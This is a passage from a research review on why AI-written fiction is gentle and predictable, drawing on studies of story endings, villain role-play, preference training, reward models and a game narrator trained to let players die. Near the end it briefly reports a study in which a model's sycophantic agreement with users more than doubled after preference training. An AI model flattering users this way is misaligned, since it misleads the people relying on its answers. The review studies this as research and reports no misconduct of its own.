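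The predictions also come from a language model, Qwen, which may share habits with the models that wrote the stories. If so, AI endings would be easier for Qwen to guess than for a person. The amateur collections are only a partial check on this, since StoryStar's average miss rate is just 0.026 above the models'. Having people predict the endings would be a better check.

In a small test with human readers, five experts in the humanities rated the tension of six stories from 1 to 5. Their ratings tended to rise with the miss rate (a rank correlation of 0.657), but with only six stories this could easily be chance (p = 0.156). As the theory predicts, the readers gave 4.8 to a story with a miss rate of 0.858 and 1.4 to one with 0.527. But they gave similar ratings to the stories with the highest miss rate (0.865, rated 2.6) and the lowest (0.449, rated 2.4). All six stories were written by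 AI, so the study's human readers never compared a model's stories with those in the *New Yorker*.

Three of the experts also judged whether individual predictions matched the real continuation. Where two experts agreed, the AI judge gave the same answer 68.3% of the time, close to the 70.5% rate at which the experts agreed with each other. In the last third of a story, the experts agreed with one another more than usual, but the judge agreed with them less. That matters because the study's most striking result is about predictability late in a story. The experts also had stricter instructions. They had to look for the same event, while the judge was told to accept a similar plot direction or a matching emotional arc.

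The ranking of *New Yorker* stories above the models' stories is probably right. It holds for most lengths and in romance, where the magazine's stories averaged 0.746 and the models' averaged 0.564. But the study is better evidence that AI stories give away their endings than that they lack danger.

### Tidy plots and stated morals

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens in stories instead of how predictable they are. They took 10,272 published short stories, had a model reduce each one to a writing prompt, and gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The full set had about 61,600 stories, averaging 4,753 words. Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 questions about each story, such as whether it has subplots and how its main conflict ends.

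| | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choices settle the outcome | 46% | 69% |
| Main conflict ends through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| How far surprises change the meaning of earlier scenes (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 2.95 |

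Resolution through acceptance is the closest of these to muted conflict. Suppose a hero owes money to a crime lord. The story can end with the hero paying, fleeing or losing a finger, or with the hero making peace with past mistakes while the crime lord disappears from the story. The last ending can be moving, but it removes the threat without anyone having to deal with it. Nearly half of the AI stories resolved their main conflict inwardly, compared with about a quarter of the human ones.

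Letting protagonists settle their own fates is less clearly a fault. Players want their choices to matter, and a hero who can't affect events would frustrate them. But if the hero's decision nearly always determines the outcome, there is less room for bad luck or for an enemy with their own plans.

Some of these differences may come from the method. The models received only a short prompt, so they had no information about any subplot it left out. Three of the five models also wrote stories averaging around 3,000 words, about half the length of the human ones, which leaves less space for subplots. Length can't explain all the differences, because Claude and GPT wrote slightly longer stories than the human authors. Gemini's answers seem fairly reliable. Two people checked 240 of them, from 12 stories, and agreed with Gemini at least as well as they agreed with each other.

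The differences also remain after the prose is edited. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, needless explanation and purple prose. A classifier that used only narrative features, such as plot and character, still told the rewritten stories from human ones almost as well as before (a score of 93.9 out of 100, down from 95.5).

A single scale of softness would not capture how the five models' stories differ. Claude's stories escalate least. GPT's subvert expectations most often (41%, against 27% to 36% for the other models) and leave reconciliations ambiguous. Gemini's have the tidiest endings even though their settings are the bleakest, with 88% classed as bleak and oppressive.

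A grim setting may do little for tension. In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) sorted sentences by how they use space, for example as somewhere characters move and handle things or as a source of mood. In the first 15 sentences of English stories, GPT-4.1 used space for mood in about 47% of sentences, compared with about 19% for human authors. The human texts dated from 1800 to 1920, so changes in literary fashion may explain part of the gap. Still, an AI game master with this habit could describe a dungeon's atmosphere at length before anything in it attacks.

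### Happy endings

The best-known evidence on happy endings dates from 2023, which is old by the standards of the field. For *Journey of ChatGPT from Prompts to Stories in Games*, Taveekitworachai, Gursesli and colleagues asked the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT for 100 short stories for a fantasy action game. All 100 ended positively. When they asked for negative endings, all 100 were negative, but when they asked for neutral ones, 19 of 100 were positive.

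ChatGPT also classified the endings, so the last figure may partly reflect how it reads neutral stories. The study had no human comparison, and a person given 300 words to write about mages and adventurers saving a kingdom would probably have them succeed. The researchers mention two possible causes, the alignment process and training data in which most stories end well, but their experiment can't separate them. The requested endings are more informative because they show that ChatGPT could write an unhappy ending whenever asked, even though it avoided them by default.

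Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) added the missing human baseline in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*. They collected plot summaries of lesser-known films from the 2020s and had GPT-4 write its own summaries from each film's title, genre and opening situation. Annotators with training in English or story analysis read 440 of the summaries and assigned each to one of seven story arcs based on a scheme by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. In *Man in a Hole*, for instance, the hero gets into trouble and then gets out of it.

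| Arc | Films | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Riches to Rags (a steady fall) | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus (a fall, a rise and a final fall) | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Rags to Riches (a steady rise) | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The first two arcs, which end badly, together account for 23.9% of the films and 3.0% of GPT-4's stories. GPT-4's shortage of unhappy endings is more striking because commercial films are not known for being gloomy. *Man in a Hole* was the most common arc in both groups, but GPT-4 used it more than half the time.

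Tian and colleagues also marked where the main turning points fell. GPT-4 introduced its characters and their goals at about the same point as the films did, but it reached the major setback and the climax earlier. In some examples, it mentioned them briefly and resolved them at once. An early climax would help explain why later models' endings are so easy to predict in the last fifth of a story, since the main question is already answered by then.

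GPT-4 was several generations old by 2026, and the newer work on endings measures different things. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos had 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing rank the endings of 25 Japanese stories to study quality and originality, not whether the endings were happy. Russell and colleagues found that tidy, inward resolutions persist in 2026 models, but a tidy ending isn't necessarily happy, since a character can come to accept a bereavement. Someone would have to repeat the arc comparison to find out whether current models still avoid ruin as consistently as GPT-4 did.

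A story can also be gentle because its problem was small to begin with. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, used GPT-4o-mini to generate 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. Elkins quotes their main result, which is that the great majority follow one plot, in which the protagonist lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events.

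The study used a small model and a single plain prompt for a 1,500-word story. A prompt that names only a country may invite folklore and festivals, and a person might also respond to it with a harvest celebration. Elkins similarly argues that, in AI fiction generally, the same model writes very different stories depending on the prompt, the settings and how people access it, so a study of defaults may reveal little about what the model can do. Defaults still matter a great deal for games, because many players type one sentence about a knight and expect the program to supply the conflict.

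### Villains who shout

A story with high stakes and an open ending can still fail if its villain is unconvincing. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called Moral RolePlay to test how well models play characters at four moral levels. They chose 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each level, and asked models to play them as an expert actor would. The prompt described the character's personality and the scene.

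An AI rater then listed everything in the performance that did not fit the character and gave each lapse a severity from 1 to 5. The final score is

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the total of the deductions, $D_m$ is the largest single deduction and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks. Suppose a model playing a scheming courtier speaks twice and commits two lapses, one of severity 3 and one of severity 1. The deductions total 4 and the largest is 3, so the score is

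$$5 - 0.5(4) - 0.1(3) + 0.15(2) = 3.0$$

The last term compensates for the extra chances to make mistakes in a longer performance. It also means two extra turns without a mistake would raise the courtier's score to 3.3.

| Moral level | Example of the type | Average score | Change from the level above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 | |
| 2. Flawed but good | A kind detective who bends the rules | 3.14 | −0.07 |
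| 3. Egoists | A courtier who serves only himself | 2.71 | −0.43 |
| 4. Villains | Joffrey in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 | −0.09 |

Most of the drop comes between flawed heroes and egoists, and outright villains are only slightly harder for the models than egoists, so the models' trouble seems to start with selfishness rather than cruelty. This matters in a game, where most opponents aren't outright villains. A merchant who cheats, a guard who wants a bribe and a rival who lies about the map are all egoists, and a model that can't keep them selfish will make them too helpful.

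Yi and colleagues blame models' poor performance as villains on safety alignment, the training that teaches models to be honest, helpful and harmless. They found that models lost the most points on traits that conflict with those aims, such as hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. They also found that Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, ranked much lower than their general ability would suggest. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the leaders on a popular chatbot ranking but came 16th of 18 as a villain.

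Reputation is a weak measure of safety training, though, and the rest of the ranking doesn't fit the explanation well. The two models ranked below Claude Opus 4.1 were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, and the researchers do not show that either had stricter safety training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another leader on the chatbot ranking, came fourth.

The results for individual traits are also mixed. Negative traits had a higher average penalty than positive ones (3.41 against 3.16). But models lost more points on loyal villains (3.74) than on cruel ones (3.33), and the penalty for loyalty was high even among moral paragons (3.43). There is no obvious reason why safety training would make a model avoid loyalty. Some of these averages are based on few characters, such as the 23 loyal villains, but they suggest that part of the difficulty is unrelated to morality.

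Models can also fail by making villains too openly hostile. In one scene from a fantasy novel, Maeve, a manipulative queen, tries to charm her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1, with its reasoning mode on, turned this into a shouting match with insults, threats and shoving. GLM-4.6, the top model for villains, kept the pair probing each other with smiles and veiled provocations. Claude's version would score as harsher on a count of angry words, but its Maeve would be the easier opponent because she gives away the location of a key for almost nothing.

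Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training may penalise deceptive language more than ordinary aggression, which would produce this pattern. Deceivers may also be harder to play, because the model has to keep track of what Maeve wants, what she says and what Erawan believes, whereas a brave soldier can mostly say what he thinks. Rarity is less likely to explain the drop at egoists, since they made up 27.5% of the characters in the researchers' full collection, more than the paragons (23.6%).

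The ratings are also uncertain because the raters were themselves post-trained language models. A good manipulator often sounds kind, so a rater that missed the manipulation behind Maeve's charm might mark down a subtle performance as out of character.

Like the *Call of Cthulhu* test, the study covered only finished models, so it can't show what safety training changed. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, nor did letting models reason before they answered (for villains, 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without).

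### One cause or several

The three faults respond differently to instructions, so they may not share a single cause. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote an unhappy ending every time someone asked for one, so its happy endings were a default that a sentence in the prompt could change. Yi and colleagues gave their models a character description and explicit instructions to be deceitful and selfish, but the models still struggled. Those experiments used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that poor villains, unlike happy endings, come more from a lack of skill than from a default.

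Tension may depend more on planning. Elkins argues that a good plot has to seem open to a reader looking forward and inevitable to a reader looking back. A model that writes a story in one pass commits to each sentence as it goes, without drafting several complete plots and choosing the best. This would make it hard for even a model with no preference for kindness to hold back a revelation. In line with this, when Sui and colleagues had three models plan before writing, the late miss rate rose for all of them without any retraining.

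Preference training could still cause some or all of these defaults. Tian and colleagues offer RLHF as one possible explanation for GPT-4's cheerfulness, and Elkins lists safety training and preference optimisation among several hypotheses, along with changes in training data and the restrictions of chat interfaces. None of these studies compared the same model at different stages of training.

### Whether readers mind

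Readers may prefer the gentler stories. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested this with 1,682 participants and six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that participants rated the AI stories higher for quality and engagement, especially when they wrongly believed a person had written them.

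In related experiments, participants read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and tried to identify the one written by a person. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they were right between about 40% and 52% of the time, no better than guessing. People with experience of AI did better than others, but people who read a lot of fiction did not.

Weisberg suggests that readers liked the AI versions because the writing was clearer and easier to process, and because the stories usually stated their themes openly. Russell and colleagues list openly stated themes as one of the marks of AI fiction. Critics may therefore dislike the same trait that other readers enjoy, and training a model on ordinary readers' ratings of single stories could lead it to state morals more often.

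With three stories on each side, the result may depend on which stories the researchers chose. A more basic limit is that a story can be absorbing without being tense. A reader can be absorbed in a warm story about a village festival without fearing for anyone in it, just as the players in the earlier experiments enjoyed easy wins.

Readers also can't notice a pattern from a single story. They may be charmed the first time a feud ends with both families at a harvest supper. But a player who has spent a month with the same model has seen many feuds end that way and expects the next one to as well, which leaves little suspense however well the model writes the scene.

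## What preference training does to conflict in stories

In 2026, two research teams tried to trace common patterns in AI stories to the models' training. One compared a single model's stories at four stages of training, and the other searched training data for the source of stock characters and settings. Preference training is an obvious possible cause, because it can turn raters' slight preference for stories in which characters succeed into a strong tendency in the model.

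### From a slight preference to a strong habit

In RLHF, developers reward high-scoring responses but also penalise the model for moving away from the version they started with, which is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the ideal solution to this problem. After training, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

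$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the response's probability in the starting model, $r$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z$ rescales the results so they add to 1. DPO has the same ideal solution.

Take the leap onto the train again. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write that the hero lands or falls, and that landing earns 1 more point of reward. If $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of landing by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The hero then lands with probability

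$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+1}\approx 0.88$$

A reward gap of 1 is not large. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to convert comparisons into rewards, it means that raters pick the successful landing about 73% of the time. The trained model therefore writes successes more often than raters preferred them, and a weaker penalty widens the difference. The table shows how often the hero lands after training, starting from even odds:

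| Comparisons in which raters prefer success | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 73% | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |

With a weak penalty, a bare majority of raters is enough to make failure rare. The effect compounds over a game. A hero who must make ten independent leaps survives them all in about 0.1% of games at even odds, but in 28% of games if the chance of surviving each leap is 88%.

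The starting model still matters. If the hero lands only 10% of the time in its stories, training with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta$ at 0.5 raises this to 45%, so the hero would still fall more than half the time. The reward also depends on the prompt. Raters who see a request for a merciless game might prefer the reply that kills the hero, and training would then make the model harsher when players ask for that.

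All this describes an optimum that real training only approximates. It also assumes that success and failure receive different rewards, a difference that none of the studies below measured.

### A taste for the familiar

Raters don't have to like happy endings for training to make stories more predictable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they call typicality bias. They treat the reward as the sum of a response's true usefulness, a bonus for being typical, and noise:

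$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

They use the probability that a base model gives a response as a measure of how typical it is, and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to this. Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

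If $\alpha$ is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones. Suppose a captured spy escapes in 60% of the starting model's continuations and dies in 40%, and the two outcomes are equally good. An exponent of 2 raises escapes to 69%, and an exponent of 5 raises them to 88%.

Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical response as more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

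This is good evidence that raters like typical text, but one can't use those values directly in the formula to predict how often spies escape. The researchers estimated them from the average probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole response. Two equally correct responses can also differ in quality. The more typical one may have been clearer or better organised, and correctness means little for a story.

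Typicality bias doesn't inherently favor kind outcomes, either. If the spy dies in 60% of the starting model's continuations, the same exponents make death more common. So the theory predicts that stories will become more alike and easier to guess, as Sui and colleagues found when they measured how predictable AI endings are. It predicts less conflict only if gentle outcomes were already the most likely.

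### One model at four stages

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used four versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. OLMo is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also releases versions from intermediate stages of training. The four versions were the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after DPO, and the final model after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

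They cut each of 3,023 *New Yorker* stories short after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Every version of the model wrote five continuations from each point, and the researchers compared these with the author's own text. They did the same with 230 stories from Tell Me a Story and 100 from StoryStar, the amateur collections that Sui and colleagues also used.

A classifier then gave each sentence the label of its strongest emotion. Li and colleagues count anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as conflict. For *New Yorker* stories, the percentages of sentences were:

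| Emotion | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Conflict fell by 39 percentage points between the base model and the final one. Of those points, 36 came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and only about two came during DPO. Taken at face value, this means that training the model to imitate example responses removed most of the conflict.

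After supervised fine-tuning, surprise and curiosity were still more common than in human writing, but DPO then nearly halved them. DPO also made the model's five continuations of the same story much more alike in style. Their variance relative to the base model fell from 0.83 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.37 after DPO. Typicality bias would produce roughly this effect, although the OLMo results can't show that it was the cause.

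Fear and sadness were both slightly more common in the final stories than in human text, so the stories mainly lacked hostility. In a game, this could produce a frightening dungeon where nobody is angry with the hero.

Li and colleagues also measured how unevenly a story moves between topics, by comparing the meanings of neighbouring sentences. A story that dwells on one scene and then jumps to another scores higher than one that moves in steady steps. On the *New Yorker* continuations, humans scored 0.104 and the base model scored 0.096, which fell to 0.089 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.081 after DPO. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks left the score unchanged.

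An example from an amateur story about snorkelling shows why unevenness is not a measure of danger. In the human version, the narrator drifts happily until a bell from the boat announces lunch. In the final model's version, a sinuous shadow moves along the sand and the narrator freezes. The human text is much more uneven because the bell interrupts suddenly, even though only the model's version contains a threat.

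### The base model's odd figures

Li and colleagues write that conflict, surprise and neutral narration all end up further from human levels than in the base model. Their *New Yorker* figures support this only for neutral narration, which went from 15.5 points below the human level to 16.4 above it. Conflict went from 26.7 points above to 12.3 below, and surprise and curiosity went from 11.5 above to 8.0 below, so both measures ended closer to the human level. For the two amateur collections, only conflict ended further away.

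The error affects Li and colleagues' argument that post-training is not like an editor removing melodrama from an overwrought draft. One of their reasons is that the final model is further from human writing than the base model was, but for emotion this is mostly untrue when the comparison is with the *New Yorker* stories. Their other reason is stronger. Human editors worked on the *New Yorker* stories too, yet those stories contain far more conflict than the final model's continuations.

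A larger problem is that the base model's very high level of conflict appears in only one of the three collections. These are the percentages of conflict sentences in each:

| Collection | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final | Part of the fall that came during SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 93% |
| Tell Me a Story | 11.2 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 63% |
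| StoryStar | 9.9 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 29% |

The base model wrote about as much conflict as people did when it continued amateur stories. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for much less of the fall in conflict in these stories than in the *New Yorker* ones, and for StoryStar more than half of the fall came during preference training (DPO). That share is rough because there were only 100 StoryStar stories, but the claim that most of the softening precedes preference training depends heavily on the *New Yorker* results.

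Those results may exaggerate the base model's hostility. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 12 sentences of about 41 words each, while the human text averaged 56 sentences of 16 words. Since the classifier gives each sentence one label, a single angry phrase might lead it to label a long run-on sentence as conflict. The researchers adjusted for the number of sentences in a continuation, but not for sentence length.

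The prompts also differed. The base model received only the unfinished story, while the later versions received it in a chat format with instructions to continue it in the same style. To check how much this mattered, Li and colleagues gave the base model similar instructions as plain text. On *New Yorker* stories, emotional charge, their combined measure of conflict, surprise and curiosity, fell from 79.0% to 68.9%, about a quarter of the difference between the base and fine-tuned models. Since surprise and curiosity rose, the instructions alone must have reduced conflict by more than ten points. On the amateur stories, they made almost no difference.

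The comparison before and after DPO avoids most of these problems, because both versions received the same prompt. Conflict fell by 21% of its previous level on *New Yorker* stories, 22% on Tell Me a Story and 31% on StoryStar. These figures are the best available estimate of the effect of preference training itself on conflict in OLMo, and they suggest the effect is moderate.

### Other models and real tension

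Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other families of models, for which they had only the base and finished versions. They used a smaller set of *New Yorker* stories in some cases, so the human figure varies. The percentages below are for emotional charge:

| Model | Human | Base | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 32B | 41.0 | 79.2 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.0 | 67.6 | 38.9 |
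| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2 | 68.4 | 35.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.1 | 55.1 | 32.8 |

Emotional charge fell sharply in every family, but only OLMo ended far below the human level. The other three finished models came within about two points of it, and their amateur stories were more emotionally charged than the human ones. Llama's finished model scored more than twice as high as the human text in both amateur collections. This does not fit well with a general claim that post-training makes fiction emotionally flat. The three models could still have too little conflict and too much surprise, since the table combines the two.

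The measure is also a limited test of tension. In a set of 1,000 sentences, the classifier found only 52% of those that contained conflict. Li and colleagues argue that such mistakes affect human and AI text equally and so make the difference between them look smaller. But the classifier may miss more conflict in AI text if finished models express hostility more politely than people do. It might hardly detect the conflict between the villains who probed each other with smiles in the best Moral RolePlay performance.

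A neutral sentence can also be tense. "She put two cups on the table and poured from different pots" contains no anger, but a reader who knows that one pot is poisoned will pay close attention. No readers took part in the study, so it doesn't show that people found the later versions duller, and Li and colleagues therefore make no claim about story quality.

The researchers also suggest that the true effect could be larger when a model writes freely, because the models they tested were continuing human stories, and the 40% or more of each story they were given set the tone. A model would normally write more freely in a game, where a player may supply only one sentence about a knight. The suggestion is plausible, but continuations alone can't confirm it.

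### Elias the lighthouse keeper

If post-training makes stories alike, it might be possible to find where the shared material comes from. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using five simple prompts, such as "Write a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo. At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%.

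People don't write like this. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in a collection of contemporary novels. It was also rare in the web text that OLMo learned from before post-training, so the researchers turned to the post-training data. They found 78,958 stories there and counted how many contained any of the 11 words:

| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with a stock word | Share |
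|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

Li and colleagues cite the study as tracing these stories to preference data because the stock words are more concentrated in the later training stages, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Supervised fine-tuning supplied almost four times as many of these stories as DPO did. Even 10.9% is far below the share in the models' own writing, so the models can't simply have learned to reproduce the proportions in the data.

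For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each pair, but DPO trains a model on how the preferred response differs from the rejected one. If both are about a lighthouse keeper, the pair does not teach the model to favor lighthouses. Counting keepers in the rejected stories as well would show whether they are more common in the preferred ones. Another easy test would be to ask earlier versions of OLMo for stories and see when Elias first appears.

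The study is about repetition, so it doesn't show that the stories lack conflict. A lighthouse story can include a shipwreck. Still, the stock material is rather cosy. The recurring characters include lighthouse keepers, clockmakers, bakers and librarians, and Hamilton and Mimno describe the setting as idyllic and pre-modern. A writer can find conflict in a clockmaker's shop, but the job doesn't suggest it the way a soldier's or a debt collector's does.

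Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models may default to the safest kinds of stories in their training data. Much of the fiction in OLMo's post-training data is fan fiction, and some of it is crude or sexual, yet the finished model rarely writes anything like it. If training penalises copyrighted characters and adult content, it shifts probability to whatever is left. Lighthouses could then become common even if no rater particularly liked them. Gentle plots might spread in the same way if training penalised violent ones. Hamilton and Mimno leave this explanation for future work.

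### What reward models like in a story

Preference training can also go wrong if the reward model misjudges what readers want. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,133 story prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones. The reward model had to give the preferred story the highest score, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Eight models built as reward models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, and four of them did worse than guessing. General assistants acting as judges did better, and GPT-4o scored highest at 66.3%. Most models picked the right story more often when the main difference was fluency than when it was creativity or characterisation. Training a storytelling model on such rewards could easily produce smoother prose without better characters.

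Xia and colleagues also found that existing reward models did much worse when the preferred story was by a person and the rejected ones by AI, and concluded that these models tend to favour AI writing. If so, preference training could reinforce the habits of earlier AI stories, including the tidy plots and inward resolutions that Russell and colleagues found.

The labels make this conclusion less certain. Four AI models voted on how to rank the AI-written stories, and people checked the rankings but decided them only when the models disagreed strongly. This may have favored GPT-4o and the other general assistants, whose judgments could resemble those of the voting models. When a human story was compared with an AI one, the human story always counted as the right answer. But the ordinary readers in Sears and Weisberg's experiment rated ChatGPT's stories higher than human ones. A reward model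 that chooses the AI story may therefore have learned popular taste quite accurately, even if critics would disagree with its choice.

None of the benchmark's five criteria (coherence, creativity, characterisation, fluency and relevance) covers conflict or loss. A simple, direct test would be to write pairs of scenes that match in length and style, with the hero landing on the train in one and falling and breaking a leg in the other, and compare their rewards. The average difference would be the missing number in the formula. Adding a request for a harsh game to half of the prompts would also show whether the reward model then scores the broken leg higher.

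### Rival causes

Preference training is only one of several possible causes of softening, and it has several ingredients of its own. The existing studies can separate some of these possibilities:

| Study | What it separates | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Stages of training in one model | The kinds of data used within a stage |
| Hamilton and Mimno | Datasets with many or few stock words | Data that contains those words from data that causes them |
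| Zhang and colleagues | Liking for typical text from judgments of correctness | Typicality from clarity and other qualities |
| Xia and colleagues | Reward models that agree with the labels from those that don't | A taste for gentle plots from a taste for AI prose |

*Example responses* are a strong candidate for the cause of the early fall in conflict. Li and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data may contain so much helpful, businesslike prose that its tone carries over into fiction. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model with either too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data. The content of the examples therefore matters more than the method.

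Softening during supervised fine-tuning doesn't rule out preference training as a cause. Stronger models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and if their own preference training had made their stories milder, OLMo could have learned the mildness from them. Yang and colleagues suspected something similar with sycophancy.

Human raters didn't choose most of the preferred responses used to train OLMo, which is a problem for the usual explanation that models become gentler because of rater taste. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OLMo 3's DPO data included 125,000 pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote the preferred response and a tiny one wrote the rejected response. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. Human taste could have influenced OLMo only indirectly, through the training of the Qwen and GPT models. Other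 developers do use human raters, so their models may have become gentler for different reasons.

*AI judges and AI-written pairs* can have unintended effects. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. The researchers also trained versions on each kind of pair separately, and the version trained only on GPT-judged pairs was less sycophantic than the one trained only on the Qwen pairs. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers changed the training data themselves.

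Something similar could happen with stories. *Olmo 3* (2025), the models' technical report, stresses that DPO works best when the two responses in a pair differ strongly. A large Qwen model probably writes more coherent stories than a tiny one, and its stories may also contain less conflict. DPO would then teach both qualities, though the developers wanted only the first. Nobody has compared the amount of conflict in the two sets of Qwen stories.

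Safety data could make a model avoid cruelty and violence, which is how Yi and colleagues explain unconvincing villains. This explanation only partly fits the OLMo figures. Li and colleagues' conflict category combines anger and disgust with annoyance and disapproval, so it covers a couple bickering over the washing-up as well as a murderer's rage. Safety data would be unlikely to remove the bickering. The four emotions are reported only as a group, so the figures don't show whether anger and disgust fell much further than annoyance. If they did, safety data would be a more likely cause.

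The *assistant persona* is harder to isolate. A finished model normally replies as a helpful assistant, and it may treat a character's troubles as problems to solve. Li and colleagues' control test shows that instructions alone can reduce conflict in a base model, at least for *New Yorker* stories. The opposite test, giving the finished model an unfinished story with no instructions or chat format, would be more useful. If the conflict returned, the persona would be suppressing conflict that the model can still write. If it didn't, training would have changed the model's storytelling more deeply.

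Optimising for a reward doesn't have to soften a story. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) trained small models to rewrite the endings of very short stories after a change in the plot. They used an AI judge that gave its lowest narrative score to any story without a disruption. In one example, Kimmy's plane to Paris crashes, killing everyone on board. A model trained to imitate human-written endings continued with Kimmy and her classmates shopping and sightseeing. The version trained with the narrative reward described the wreckage at the bottom of the ocean and didn't bring anyone back to life.

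## What products and chat logs show

Latitude, the company behind *AI Dungeon*, has trained its own models to make stories harsher. In January 2025 it published Wayfarer, a narrator that lets the player's character fail and die, and said players had been asking for one. In chat logs from a general assistant, by contrast, many people ask for the same familiar story again and again. The two sources cover different people, and neither shows conclusively what players want.

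### Training a model to let players die

Latitude explains in its public description of *Wayfarer 12B* why it made the model. It had heard "over and over" from players that modern models were too nice and never let them fail or die. It blamed RLHF, which it believed had trained most models away from darkness, violence and conflict.

Latitude needed stories in which players fail, so it had language models write them. It took existing scenarios from *AI Dungeon* and had one model narrate while a second played the hero. The second model imitated five types of player, each starting from a different faction or location, so every scenario produced five playthroughs. Neither model could see the other's reasoning, so the hero could act in ways the narrator couldn't predict. A single model writing both sides could have made the hero do whatever the plot needed. Each run ended when the hero died or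 the text reached 8,000 tokens, roughly 6,000 words.

Latitude then trained an open base model, Mistral's NeMo, in two stages of supervised fine-tuning. The first stage used 180,000 examples of instructions and answers, and the second used half text adventures and half role-play. The company wanted a pessimistic tone, with frequent failure and no "plot armor", the convention that heroes survive because the plot depends on them.

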